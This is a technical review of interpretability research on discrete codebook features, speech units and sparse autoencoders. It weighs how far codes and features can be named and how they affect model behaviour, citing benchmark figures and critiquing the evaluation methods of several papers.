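Most of the codes in a trained codebook may never be used. Tamkin and colleagues counted the active codes in the single-code model of the 100-state machine, which has 20 codebooks of 10,000 codes each. Over 10,240 test sequences, the number of active codes per codebook ranged from 11 to 3,071. In total, about 13,900 of the 200,000 codes, or 7%, were active.

The codebook with 11 active codes belongs to the first MLP block, where codes respond to single digits. There are only ten digits, so there was little need for more codes. But codes can also go unused because only chosen codes receive gradients during training. A code that starts far from all the network's vectors isn't chosen, so it doesn't move and is no more likely to be chosen later. *Channel-wise Vector Quantization* (2026), a paper on images, calls the general problem codebook collapse and finds that ordinary vector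 quantisation quickly ends up using only a small subset of its codes.

Tamkin and colleagues got worse accuracy when they started with a smaller codebook, the obvious remedy for unused codes. The extra codes seem to help during training even if they end up unused, perhaps because they give the network more starting points. Other researchers try to keep more codes in use. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) hides a random subset of the codes on 10% of training passes so that others can be selected. Another common approach is to set the initial codes by clustering the data before training, though Tamkin and colleagues saw no benefit from it.

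So the nominal size of a codebook is a poor guide to the number of units to interpret. Even the codes that are used differ greatly in how often they are active. In the children's-story model, a few were active extremely often and a great many hardly ever, a pattern similar to word frequencies in ordinary text. A researcher therefore has plenty of examples for naming the common codes but very few for the rest.

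### What happens when the original model stays frozen

Finetuning lets the network adapt to its codebooks. To see how much this matters, Tamkin and colleagues froze the original model and trained only the codes, once with the full loss and once with the reconstruction term alone. The second setup is close to putting a VQ-VAE codebook at every layer. They also tried starting from random weights instead of a trained model. The figures below are for attention codebooks and give next-token accuracy for the two language models and the share of valid moves for the 100-state machine.

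| Model | Whole network finetuned | Random start | Frozen, full loss | Frozen, reconstruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, 24 layers | 46.16% | 38.53% | 31.22% | 28.35% |
| Children's stories, 1 layer | 57.91% | 55.67% | 47.08% | 51.73% |
| 100-state machine, 4 layers | 96.39% | 52.35% | 58.48% | 43.44% |

The WikiText model's accuracy drops by 15 points when the model is frozen and by 18 when the codes are trained only to reconstruct. (The paper's main results give its finetuned accuracy as 46.68%, slightly above the 46.16% here.) One likely reason is that errors build up across layers. Each layer of a frozen model receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers below, can't adjust to them, and adds another error.

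These numbers probably somewhat understate how well frozen models can do. On the children's stories, codes trained only to reconstruct did better than codes trained both to reconstruct and to predict, which is odd because the score is prediction accuracy. This suggests that the settings were poor for at least one of the two, and the team says it did not tune each version exhaustively. Some of the gap on the stories also comes from finetuning itself, which raised the original model's accuracy from 56.22% to 59.27% without codebooks, a gain of about three points that a frozen model doesn't get.

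Even so, the codes in the WikiText model work as well as they do because the rest of the network changed to suit them, so a code for months doesn't show how the original model represents months. The original may also represent them, since 20,000 steps of finetuning is unlikely to have replaced everything the model had learned. But it may do so in a different layer, or mix months with other things that the codebook happened to separate. To show that the finding applies to the original, someone would have to find a matching pattern there and test whether changing that pattern has the same effect.

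This matters a great deal for auditing a model that is already in use, but hardly at all for someone who plans to use the codebook model itself. Post-hoc codebooks, such as those in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), are better suited to such audits.

### Later networks with trained-in codebooks

Codebook features date from 2023, and 410 million parameters is tiny by current standards. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey models designed to be interpretable from the start. They use codebook features as their example of a discrete bottleneck that needs no labelled concepts. They note that the results cover fairly small models and few tasks, and they treat behaviour at larger scales as an open question. Later work has mostly trained codebooks into small or specialised networks,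 so it doesn't answer that question.

The closest successor is *CodeUnlearn* (Wu, Dossou and Liu, 2024), which adds one codebook to T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, and trains the model to translate books from English into French. The codebook sits in the third layer of the encoder, after the attention output has joined the residual stream, so information can't bypass it as it can in the design of Tamkin and colleagues. Wu and colleagues preferred a single codebook because it is easier to trace than one for every head. It has 25,000 codes, of which eight are active at a time. Allowing only one active code made the model much worse.

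Wu and colleagues tested the codes by deleting them. To find the codes for "love", they took 500 passages containing the word, made copies with an unrelated word in its place, and picked out the codes that were significantly more common in the originals. They then deleted these codes and measured how much of its improvement from training the model lost. A loss of 100% means it translated no better than T5-small without that training. With 207 codes deleted, the loss on BLEU, a standard translation score, was 113% for sentences about love and 38% for unrelated ones. The losses were 72% and 10% for "captain", and 145% and 88% for "wish".

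Deleting the codes clearly hurt performance more on the targeted text than on other text, which is decent evidence that the codes carry information about particular topics. But the deletions were not very precise, since a 38% loss on unrelated sentences is large. A 5% significance threshold, applied to many codes at once, will also let some through by chance. The team reports that deleting the codes for "love" hurt performance on sentences with "like" too, and takes this as a sign that it had removed a wider concept. Some of that drop may just be the same damage seen on unrelated sentences.

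*Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025) makes bolder claims on much thinner evidence. The model is a two-layer classifier that uses 256 discrete symbols to sort news stories into four categories. Liu claims that the symbols let a reader follow each decision and that a second phase of training makes them purer. But the sentence reporting the gain in purity has bracketed placeholders where the two averages should be. Liu also calls the gain statistically significant, yet says elsewhere in the paper that there was no formal hypothesis testing.

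The figures Liu does report are weak. Accuracy was 50.94% after the first phase and 47.32% after the second, on a task where guessing gives about 25%. The paper's main example is symbol 227, which supposedly helps the model recognise a basketball story, but only 34.95% of its uses are associated with sport. The model also adds each symbol to the original vector through an adjustable gate, so the full continuous vector still gets through and the symbols need not explain the decision. One of the training losses pushes symbols to match the news categories, so even if Liu had shown high purity, it would have come partly from the labels.

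Other recent designs place the codebook between two halves of a network, as the VQ-VAE does. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a version of T5 whose decoder receives only codes instead of the encoder's vectors. *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR* (2025) uses 1,024 codes in a speech recogniser to separate speech from background noise. Each code is updated without gradients, using a moving average of the vectors assigned to it. In these designs, everything that passes from the first half to the second must go through the codes, but the rest of the network stays continuous. The codes therefore show what passes between the two halves, but not how either half works.

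*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) has a language model reason in codes instead of words. Its method turns written reasoning into images, compresses the images into codes and adds the codes to the model's vocabulary. A separate decoder, trained to recover the original text, turns the codes back into readable steps, so the reader doesn't have to name thousands of codes by hand. But the decoder is itself a capable text model, and it could write a fluent step based more on what text usually comes next than on the codes. A good test would be to swap individual codes and check whether both the decoded text and the final answer change to match.

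## What codes stand for in text and speech models

What a code stands for is easiest to check when we already know what the network has to track. In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues ran their first tests on sequences from an artificial machine whose states they had defined. Ordinary text has no predefined states to check against, so their tests on language models rely on patterns they noticed in the codes. Speech falls in between. Nobody designed it, but phoneticians agree fairly well on which sounds a recording contains, and their labels don't depend on any codebook.

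### A machine with known states

The machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and from each state it can move to ten others with equal probability. The transformer reads each state as two digits, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict well, it has to combine two digits into a state, identify which states can follow, and produce one of them a digit at a time. The transformer is small, with four layers and 128 numbers in each hidden state.

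Tamkin and colleagues analysed the version with codebooks on both the attention heads and the MLP blocks, and one active code per codebook. In the last three MLP layers, they found many codes of two types. State codes are active on the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 of 40. State-plus-digit codes are active on a particular digit immediately after a particular state, such as a 5 after 40. The machine allows 686 combinations of state and next digit.

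The codes for the 686 combinations are better evidence than the codes for the 100 states that a codebook can separate concepts that share neurons. With only 128 numbers, a network that tracks all the combinations has to overlap some of them. It could represent the 100 states without superposition by giving each state its own number.

The team then used each state code as a detector for its state and compared it with the neuron that detected that state most precisely at the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, against 70.5% for the best neurons. This is a fairly clean test because the machine's rules fixed the labels in advance. But the 97.1% covers only the state codes, and the team also found codes with no discernible pattern. Some attention codes are active on all states that begin with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, which have nothing else in common. The team suggests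 that these codes may be a step towards identifying the full state, or a leftover with no function.

The codes also become less specific in later layers. Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if only one state, or only one state-plus-digit combination, activates it, which is stricter than measuring purity as a share of tokens. Nearly all codes are pure in the first layer, and the share falls after that. In the last MLP layer only 247 codes are active, far fewer than the number of states and combinations, so some states or combinations have to share a code.

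When two states activate the same code, the tokens that can follow them are much more alike than for a random pair of states. The team's explanation is that early layers identify the current state and later layers prepare the prediction, so in the later layers the difference between two states with similar successors hardly matters. A shared code looks polysemantic to someone who lists the states that activate it, but it may have a clear interpretation based on the tokens that can come next.

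The network uses these codes, since replacing the state codes in all the MLP layers at once moves its prediction almost all the way to the one for the new state. This shift was averaged over 500 random transitions and measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Replacing state-plus-digit codes moved the prediction even closer, making it nearly identical to the one for the new state. Changing the codes in all the attention layers had much less effect, so the information seems to be mainly in the MLP layers.

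All this comes from the network whose share of valid moves had fallen from 96.77% to 63.65%. Picking states at random would make 10% of moves valid, so the network has clearly learned a lot about the machine, but more than a third of its moves are invalid.

The network must choose a valid next move as well as recognise the current state, so its codes can identify states with 97.1% precision even though some of its moves are invalid. The sharing of codes between states in later layers may explain some of these errors. If two states share a code but only six of their ten successors, a prediction that suits both will sometimes produce a move that is valid only from the other state. Using larger codebooks and allowing 16 active codes raises the share of valid moves to 91.53%. But the 97.1% precision was measured in the single-code model, and a network with 16 active codes could use several of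 them to represent one state.

### Codes in language models

The codes in the team's two language models cover a wide range of patterns. The 24-layer model finetuned on Wikipedia has codes for months after a preposition, names beginning with B, years in the 2000s and units of area. The one-layer model finetuned on children's stories has codes for fighting, fire and negative emotions. The team picked these examples by hand. The Stanford AI Lab post says many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance, and neither the post nor the paper gives the share of codes that have a clear meaning.

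The main measurement uses regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. For example, `2\d\d\d` matches any four-digit number that starts with 2. Tamkin and colleagues collected codes from the larger model that seemed to follow a simple rule and wrote a regular expression for each rule. They then measured each code's precision, which is how often the text matched when the code was active. For comparison, they searched all the neurons for the one with the highest precision at the code's recall. On average, the codes' precision was over 30% higher than that of the best neurons.

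This result shows that some codes pick out simple patterns better than any single neuron does, but not that codes in general are easier to name than neurons. The comparison favours the codes because the team started from codes that already looked interpretable and then fitted the patterns to them. A neuron that detected something slightly different, such as years in dates of birth, would score badly even if it were precise. Nobody ran the reverse test of writing patterns for the clearest neurons and searching the codebooks for a match.

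Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a possible slight bias and argue that searching every neuron mitigates it. This helps, but there were still many more codes than neurons to choose from. The model has 3.84 million codes, though many may be dead. If its MLP blocks have the usual four neurons for each of the 1,024 numbers in the residual stream, the whole network has about 98,000 neurons. With nearly forty times as many candidates, one would expect more clean examples among the codes even if a typical code were no clearer than a typical neuron.

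The patterns are also imperfect. The one for countries leaves out some countries and spellings, so some correct activations count as mistakes. The team thinks this lowers the measured precision of both codes and neurons.

The best single neuron is also a weak baseline, and the test includes no SAE or probe. A linear probe trained on the same labels could combine all the numbers in a hidden state, and it would probably identify years beginning with 2 almost perfectly. So the result is evidence about whether codes improve on individual neurons, which was the natural question in 2023, but not about whether they improve on SAE features or probe directions.

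Regular expressions also can't test codes that are active near a concept instead of on it. The code for fighting can be active on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". The code for fire is active on most of "It can hurt you and" in a passage where a mother explains that fire isn't a toy. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information in nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention when needed. If so, the code carries information about fire, but a pattern matching the word "fire" would give it very low precision. A judge who only had to say whether the code was active somewhere in the passage would do much better. Someone naming such a code has to decide whether it stands for a kind of word or for what the passage is about.

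### Steering by topic

The evidence that these codes affect what the model writes comes from an experiment on topics. The team found codes that were active on more than half the tokens in a passage and kept those that were often active on other passages about the same topic. They then activated these codes on every token of a prompt and of the model's output.

The steered models have eight active codes in each attention head. The milder steering method replaces the head's least similar active code with the topic code, and the stronger one replaces all eight with copies of the topic code. The table shows how often the Wikipedia model's text mentioned each topic.

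| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

For football, the stronger method changed eight of the model's 384 attention heads. For the children's stories, the team reports results only for the milder method, which worked better there. It raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65%, flowers from 0% to 90% and fire from 2.5% to 100%.

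Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests that the team generated 40 texts for each condition. If so, the football count rose from 3 texts to 38, far too large a change to be chance. The milder method's increases for films (11 texts to 17) and songs (8 to 13) could easily be chance.

A text counted as mentioning a topic if a simple word search found one of the topic's keywords. The football keywords were "football", "soccer", "goal", "stadium", "fifa", "player", "trophy" and "league". The only keyword for video games was "game", so a report of a chess game would count. The princess keywords were "prince", "crown", "king" and "castle", and 40% of the unsteered stories already matched. If the search also matched parts of longer words, "looking" would have counted because it contains "king". These problems affect steered and unsteered text alike, so they can't explain the large increases,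 but they make the exact percentages hard to interpret.

The word search also doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, so a method that forced the word "football" into every text would score 100%. With the video-game codes active, the model completed the prompt "The war was fought" with a sentence that is grammatical and on topic but calls the war "only the second game to deal with one-on-one battles". Tamkin and colleagues say that the small model's steered stories are often incoherent, although its unsteered ones are simple too.

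Even with these weaknesses, the steering result is stronger evidence than the regular-expression test that the codes carry meaning the network uses. The team chose the codes by looking at the text that activated them, and steering with those codes then produced text about the predicted topic. General damage to the model wouldn't make it write about football. But the results cover eleven topics and compare steering only with no steering, so they don't show whether a sparse feature or a probe direction would have worked as well with less damage to the text.

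### Speech codes and phonemes

A phoneme is a sound that can distinguish one word from another, such as the "b" and "p" in "bat" and "pat". Some speech recordings have a phoneme label for every slice of a few hundredths of a second. Human annotators made some of these labels, and software made the rest by aligning a known transcript with the audio. None of the labels were made to fit the codes. The codes are used for quite different purposes in different speech models.

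In the VQ-VAE, the codes are a true bottleneck, because the decoder has to rebuild the recording from only the codes and a speaker label. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a version that represents each second of speech with 25 codes from a set of 128. They assigned each code to whichever of 41 phonemes it most often coincided with. This mapping gave the right phoneme 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common phoneme.

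This is a striking result for a model that had never seen a phoneme label, but half the assignments were wrong. Some of the errors may come from timing, since each code covers 40 milliseconds and can straddle two sounds. Van den Oord and colleagues also point out that a code's meaning could depend on the codes before it, which a lookup table with one phoneme per code would not capture.

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's speech model of the same name, which learns from unlabelled audio and uses codes only as training targets. The model masks about half of each recording before it reaches the transformer. For each masked moment, the transformer has to pick the correct quantised vector from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones. Each quantised vector combines one entry from each of two codebooks of 320, giving up to 102,400 combinations. The transformer's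 inputs and hidden states stay continuous.

Baevski and colleagues plot how often each code coincides with each phoneme in TIMIT, a labelled collection of American English speech, but they don't give an overall score. *A Comparison of Discrete Latent Variable Models for Speech Representation Learning* (2020) does the same for vq-wav2vec, an earlier model of this type. Many of its codes specialise in particular phonemes, and a large number correspond to vowels and silence. Silence is a frequent label in the data, so some codes would often coincide with it even without specialising.

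In an experiment with wav2vec 2.0, the detail that codes like these discard was useful in the transformer's inputs but harmful in its training targets. With continuous inputs and quantised targets, the finished speech recogniser got 7.97% of words wrong. Quantising the inputs as well raised this to 12.18%, because the transformer had less information to work with. Making both continuous gave 8.58%. Baevski and colleagues explain that continuous targets contain details of the speaker and the background noise, which make it easier for the model to pick out the correct answer without learning much about speech.

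HuBERT, a related model, also uses discrete units as targets, but gets them from k-means clustering, which groups vectors around a fixed number of average points. The first round of training uses clusters of basic acoustic measurements, and the next uses clusters of the first-round model's hidden states. The clustering happens outside the network and does not change its hidden states, so clusters fitted to a finished HuBERT model are a post-hoc codebook with one active code per vector.

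*HuBERT* (2021) scores these units with phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), the share of the uncertainty about the phoneme that disappears once one knows the unit:

PNMI = 1 − *H*(phoneme | unit) / *H*(phoneme)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally common phonemes give 2 bits of uncertainty. A unit that narrows them down to two equally likely ones leaves 1 bit, so the PNMI is 0.5. The table below gives the PNMI for several sets of units and the word error rate of a recogniser trained on each set, measured on difficult audiobook recordings.

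| Source of the units | Number of units | PNMI | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic measurements | 500 | 0.276 | 18.40% |
| HuBERT, first round, layer 6 | 500 | 0.637 | 11.91% |
| HuBERT, second round, layer 9 | 500 | 0.704 | 10.75% |
| Recogniser trained on transcripts | 8,976 | 0.809 | 10.38% |

Repeated clustering runs elsewhere in the paper give about 0.68 for the first-round units. The second-round units come surprisingly close to those from a system that was trained with transcripts and has about eighteen times as many units. Units that matched the phonemes better also made better training targets.

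PNMI doesn't require each phoneme to have its own unit, though. *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification* (2024) reports that 500 k-means units from a pretrained speech model have a phone purity of 0.685, meaning that 68.5% of moments carry their unit's most common phoneme. The cluster purity is only 0.093, meaning that a phoneme's most common unit covers on average 9.3% of that phoneme's occurrences. In the terms used for naming codes, precision is fairly good and recall is very low.

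The low recall is mostly due to context. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (2023) finds that the same phoneme gets different units depending on the sounds around it. This fits with *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026), which argues that a hidden state uses separate sets of directions to represent the current sound and its neighbours. K-means compares whole vectors, so it would tend to split a phoneme by its neighbours. An accurate label for many units would then be something like "the 'a' after a 'k'".

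Plots can make the match between units and phonemes look closer than it is. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (Labrak et al., 2025) plots 250 units from WavLM, another speech model, against phonemes and finds a clear diagonal. But the units are k-means clusters, which are numbered arbitrarily, so a diagonal appears only after someone sorts them by phoneme, and sorting would make a weaker match look fairly diagonal too.

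Speech units that match phones more closely aren't always more useful. Finetuning the speech model in *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification* on phoneme labels raised its units' phone purity from 0.685 to 0.858. When a speech recogniser transcribed audio rebuilt from the units, its word error rate fell from 11.61% to 10.97% on difficult recordings, but rose from 3.84% to 4.24% on clean ones and from 6.58% to 7.95% on another set of read speech.

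### What quantising removes

Many speech systems use k-means units as a bottleneck: later stages receive only the units and can't recover whatever they leave out. According to *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), an early speech-only language model called GSLM treated the units as "pseudo text" and learned to continue the sequence.

Of the information that discrete speech codes lose, tone is the best measured. In Mandarin and Yorùbá, changing a syllable's pitch can make it a different word. In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) trained probes on frozen HuBERT-type models for both languages to identify vowels and their tones, using either the continuous hidden states or quantised versions of them. On Mandarin, k-means with 500 clusters left the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) at 0.99 for vowels but cut it from 0.94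 to 0.70 for tones. On Yorùbá, the vowel score fell from 0.97 to 0.95 and the tone score from 0.92 to 0.77.

Osakuade and King think this happens because vowels differ from each other much more than tones do in the model's hidden states. Suppose two vowels are at 0 and 10 on one axis and two tones are at 0 and 1 on another. A codebook with two entries will place its entries at (0, 0.5) and (10, 0.5), which separates the vowels but discards the tone. Subtracting the chosen entry from each vector leaves only the tone, at −0.5 or 0.5, which a second codebook with two entries can capture.

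This trick works on real speech too, though it doesn't recover everything. The table gives F1 scores for tone.

| Method | Codebook entries | Mandarin | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous hidden states | – | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| K-means | 500 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Neural codebook, one level | 500 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Neural codebook, four levels | 4 × 125 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| K-means, two levels | 50 + 450 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

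The two-level k-means method first groups whole vowel segments into 50 clusters, roughly one per phoneme, and then groups the residuals into 450 more. Like the plain version, it has 500 entries to name, but it can describe 22,500 combinations (50 × 450). A single k-means codebook with 5,000 entries did better still on Mandarin, scoring 0.87, but it has ten times as many entries to name.

This is one of the few direct comparisons between codes and continuous hidden states on the same labels, and the continuous states clearly do better for tone. However, it tests how much information about tone each representation carries, not whether a single code or direction stands for a tone. The probe in the k-means result above was a small neural network that read the code vectors for a whole vowel in order, so the 0.70 is a score for a sequence of codes. A single code probably carries less information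 about tone. The probe on the continuous states wasn't linear either, so the 0.94 doesn't mean that one direction in the hidden state stands for tone.

Researchers have also begun training SAEs on speech models. *AudioSAE* (2026) covers every encoder layer of HuBERT and of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. But no published test seems to score sparse features and k-means units from the same speech model against the same phoneme or tone labels, although the labels and models are readily available.

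Losing the speaker's voice can be an advantage. Van den Oord and colleagues gave their decoder the speaker's identity separately, so there was little need for the codes to carry it. When they changed the identity and kept the codes, the model produced the same words in a different voice. But the rhythm and intonation of the rebuilt speech also changed, and the speaker label couldn't restore them.

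The amount of information that units carry about the speaker's voice depends on the size of the codebook. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* compares units with labels for phoneme, speaker and gender. As the number of units grows, the match with speaker and gender keeps improving, while the match with phonemes peaks and then declines. A researcher who enlarges a codebook to get purer phoneme units may therefore get some units that partly stand for a type of voice. Continuous states may avoid this problem, because *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* cites evidence that speaker information has its own set of directions, at right angles to the others, so one could read it separately from the sounds.

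Timing is a separate problem, because a unit can change in the middle of a sound. In *DiscoPhon*, Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026) tested units in twelve languages that were not in the underlying models' original training data. With 256 units, average PNMI ranged from 47% to 65%, depending on the model and whether it had received ten hours of extra training in each language. The researchers then assigned each unit to its most common phoneme and compared the resulting transcription with the correct one. Even the best model had an average phone error rate of about 62% on the six test languages.

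Most of the errors were insertions, meaning phonemes in the transcription that weren't in the speech. Insertions made up 69% of one model's errors after the extra training. That model's error rate ranged from 41% for Basque to 96% for Mandarin. When Poli and colleagues allowed only one unit per phoneme, which would be ideal for someone reading the codes, every model's average error rate exceeded 100%. The rate can exceed 100% because it is the number of errors, including insertions, divided by the number of phonemes in the speech.

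Some of this comes from the clustering method, since k-means labels each moment independently of its neighbours. *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024) replaces k-means with a hidden Markov model that models how long sounds last and which ones tend to follow each other. On HuBERT's hidden states, this raised phone purity by about four percentage points in both speech collections tested.

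## How sparse autoencoders produce features, and how well these can be named

Like k-means, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the hidden states of a frozen network with a learned list of vectors. A k-means unit records only which cluster a hidden state falls into, whereas an SAE can add several vectors together, each scaled by its own strength.

The encoder turns a hidden state *h* into a long list of strengths *z*, one for each feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, giving an approximation *ĥ*. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used:

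*z* = ReLU(*E*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c*. Each row of *E* is a pattern that the encoder compares with the hidden state. ReLU sets negative results to zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. Each column of *D* is a feature's direction. A feature therefore has one vector for detecting it and another for rebuilding the hidden state, whereas Tamkin and colleagues' design uses the same vector for both.

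The training loss is:

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the strengths, so it pushes most of them to zero. Training also keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise, doubling the length of each direction and halving each strength would halve the penalty without changing the output.

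### What happens to weak activations

The L1 penalty removes weak activations and shrinks all stronger ones by the same amount. For a single feature with true strength *a* and activation *z*, the loss is (*a* − *z*)² + *λz*. This is lowest at *z* = *a* − *λ*/2, or at zero if *a* is below *λ*/2.

Two popular alternatives avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, sets any strength below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows what each method does to three features at right angles to one another, with true strengths of 5, 2 and 0.4.

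| Method | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, *λ* = 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1, 3 and 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The choice of activation function affects naming because descriptions usually fit weak activations worst. With TopK, whether a weak activation is kept depends on the other features active on that token. A feature for French might be active at strength 2 in one sentence and off in another that is just as French, because *k* other features were stronger, and this lowers its recall. JumpReLU doesn't have this problem, but a high threshold can make a feature seem to match its name better than it does by setting the weak activations that don't fit to zero.

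Because the network stays frozen, a bad SAE does it no harm, but the SAE's features may miss part of the hidden state. When Bricken and colleagues replaced an MLP's activations with the output of an SAE with 4,096 features, they kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text. With 131,072 features, they kept 94.5%. What the SAE misses still affects what the original model writes, but no feature accounts for it. A trained-in codebook misses nothing in this way at the point where it sits, since later layers receive only the codes.

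SAEs also seem to leave fewer units unused. Of the 4,096 features, 168 were never active on 100 million examples and another 292 almost never were. The team limited the number of inactive features by periodically resetting them to match hidden states that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

### Naming features in a one-layer model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. Only one person, a member of the team, rated a sample of 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The rater scored different ranges of activation strength separately, covering 412 ranges in all. The median score on a 14-point scale was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

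Anthropic's language model Claude then described the units and used each description to predict which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. The SAE's training never involves the model's output, so if a description based on the input also predicts the effect on the output, the feature probably isn't just a pattern in the text.

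One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That second share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its strength is above 5. So "Arabic script" describes the feature's strong activations very well but its weakest ones poorly. The team chose this example partly because a program can recognise Arabic characters, which makes this feature easier to check than most.

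### Transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP's output describes what the MLP wrote, but not how the MLP computed it. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, with a sparse layer of features in between. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two and added a version of their own, the skip transcoder:

*f*(*x*) = *W*₂ TopK(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *Sx* + *b*₂

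The extra term *Sx* handles whatever part of the MLP's work a single matrix can do, which leaves the features to explain the rest.

Llama 3.1 70B described about 500 features from each dictionary and also acted as the judge. It was given examples from ten levels of activation strength, so the descriptions weren't based only on the strongest activations. The table gives results with 32 active features per token. The last two columns show how much the model's loss rises when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's.

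| Model | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Simulation, SAE | Simulation, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 0.28 | 0.47 | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 0.34 | 0.44 | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 0.35 | 0.44 | 1.60% | 0.53% |

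The skip transcoder does better in every comparison. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, its lead in naming is the smallest of the four, but its lead on loss is the largest. Most of the improvement in naming doesn't depend on the skip connection. On Pythia 160M, a plain transcoder without it scored 78.7% on detection, but raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did.

It isn't clear why transcoder features are easier to name. Paulo and colleagues suggest that predicting what a component does gives better features than compressing what it produced. But the transcoder also encodes the MLP's input rather than its output, and the input may be easier to describe. Training an SAE on the same input would help separate the two explanations. The skip transcoder's low loss comes partly from *S*, a large matrix with no named features, and the team leaves interpreting it for future work.

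In one test, skip transcoders and SAEs detected labelled concepts such as sentiment about equally well, even though the skip transcoders' features had better names. Skip transcoders had a small advantage in later layers.

### Naming tens of thousands of features

In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe all 36,864 features of an SAE for SmolLM2, a small open model, using the 16 contexts where each feature was most active. They don't score the descriptions, but some are plainly poor. One covers file extensions, the "M" in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Several others describe bullets and arrows in menus in nearly interchangeable terms.

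In a few descriptions, GPT-5 mini wrote that the feature responds to words inside double angle brackets. The prompt used those brackets to mark the active tokens, and the model probably treated them as part of the text. A detection test with unmarked passages might catch this error, since a judge looking for brackets wouldn't find any.

Scores from different studies can differ widely even for the same model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average detection score of 0.90 for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, compared with the 75.8% that Paulo and colleagues found. The first SAE was applied to the residual stream and the second to MLP outputs. The studies also used different describers, judges and test passages, so neither number is much use as a general measure of how well sparse features can be named.

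### Splitting

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In the one-layer model, an SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, and an SAE with 4,096 features had three. One of the three was active mostly on letters and another on digits. The third seemed to have no pattern until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings and found that it was more active on base64 that encoded ordinary text. An SAE with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

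The division between letters and digits reflects a distinction the model uses. The tokeniser merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token in base64 is hardly ever followed by another digit. The digit feature therefore raises the probability that the next token is a digit much less than the letter feature does.

Bricken and colleagues regard splitting as mostly harmless because they think a small dictionary summarises the model's features and a larger one adds detail. This view has some merit, since splitting revealed a feature for base64 that encodes text, which nobody would have thought to look for. But splitting also means that the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, and that a name can stop being right when someone trains a bigger one. One of their dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.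 The features don't form a neat tree, because some merge as others split.

Codebooks should split concepts at least as much as sparse autoencoders do. A codebook that picks one code per token can't combine "base64" with "digit", so it needs a separate code for each combination worth distinguishing. There is some evidence of this in speech models, where k-means clustering divides each phoneme among many units according to the sounds around it. One could test this in a language model by training codebooks of several sizes on the same layer and comparing how they split one concept, such as months.

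### Absorption

Splitting can also leave gaps in a general feature. Paulo and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The first should be active on "lion" but may not be, because the second has absorbed its role there.

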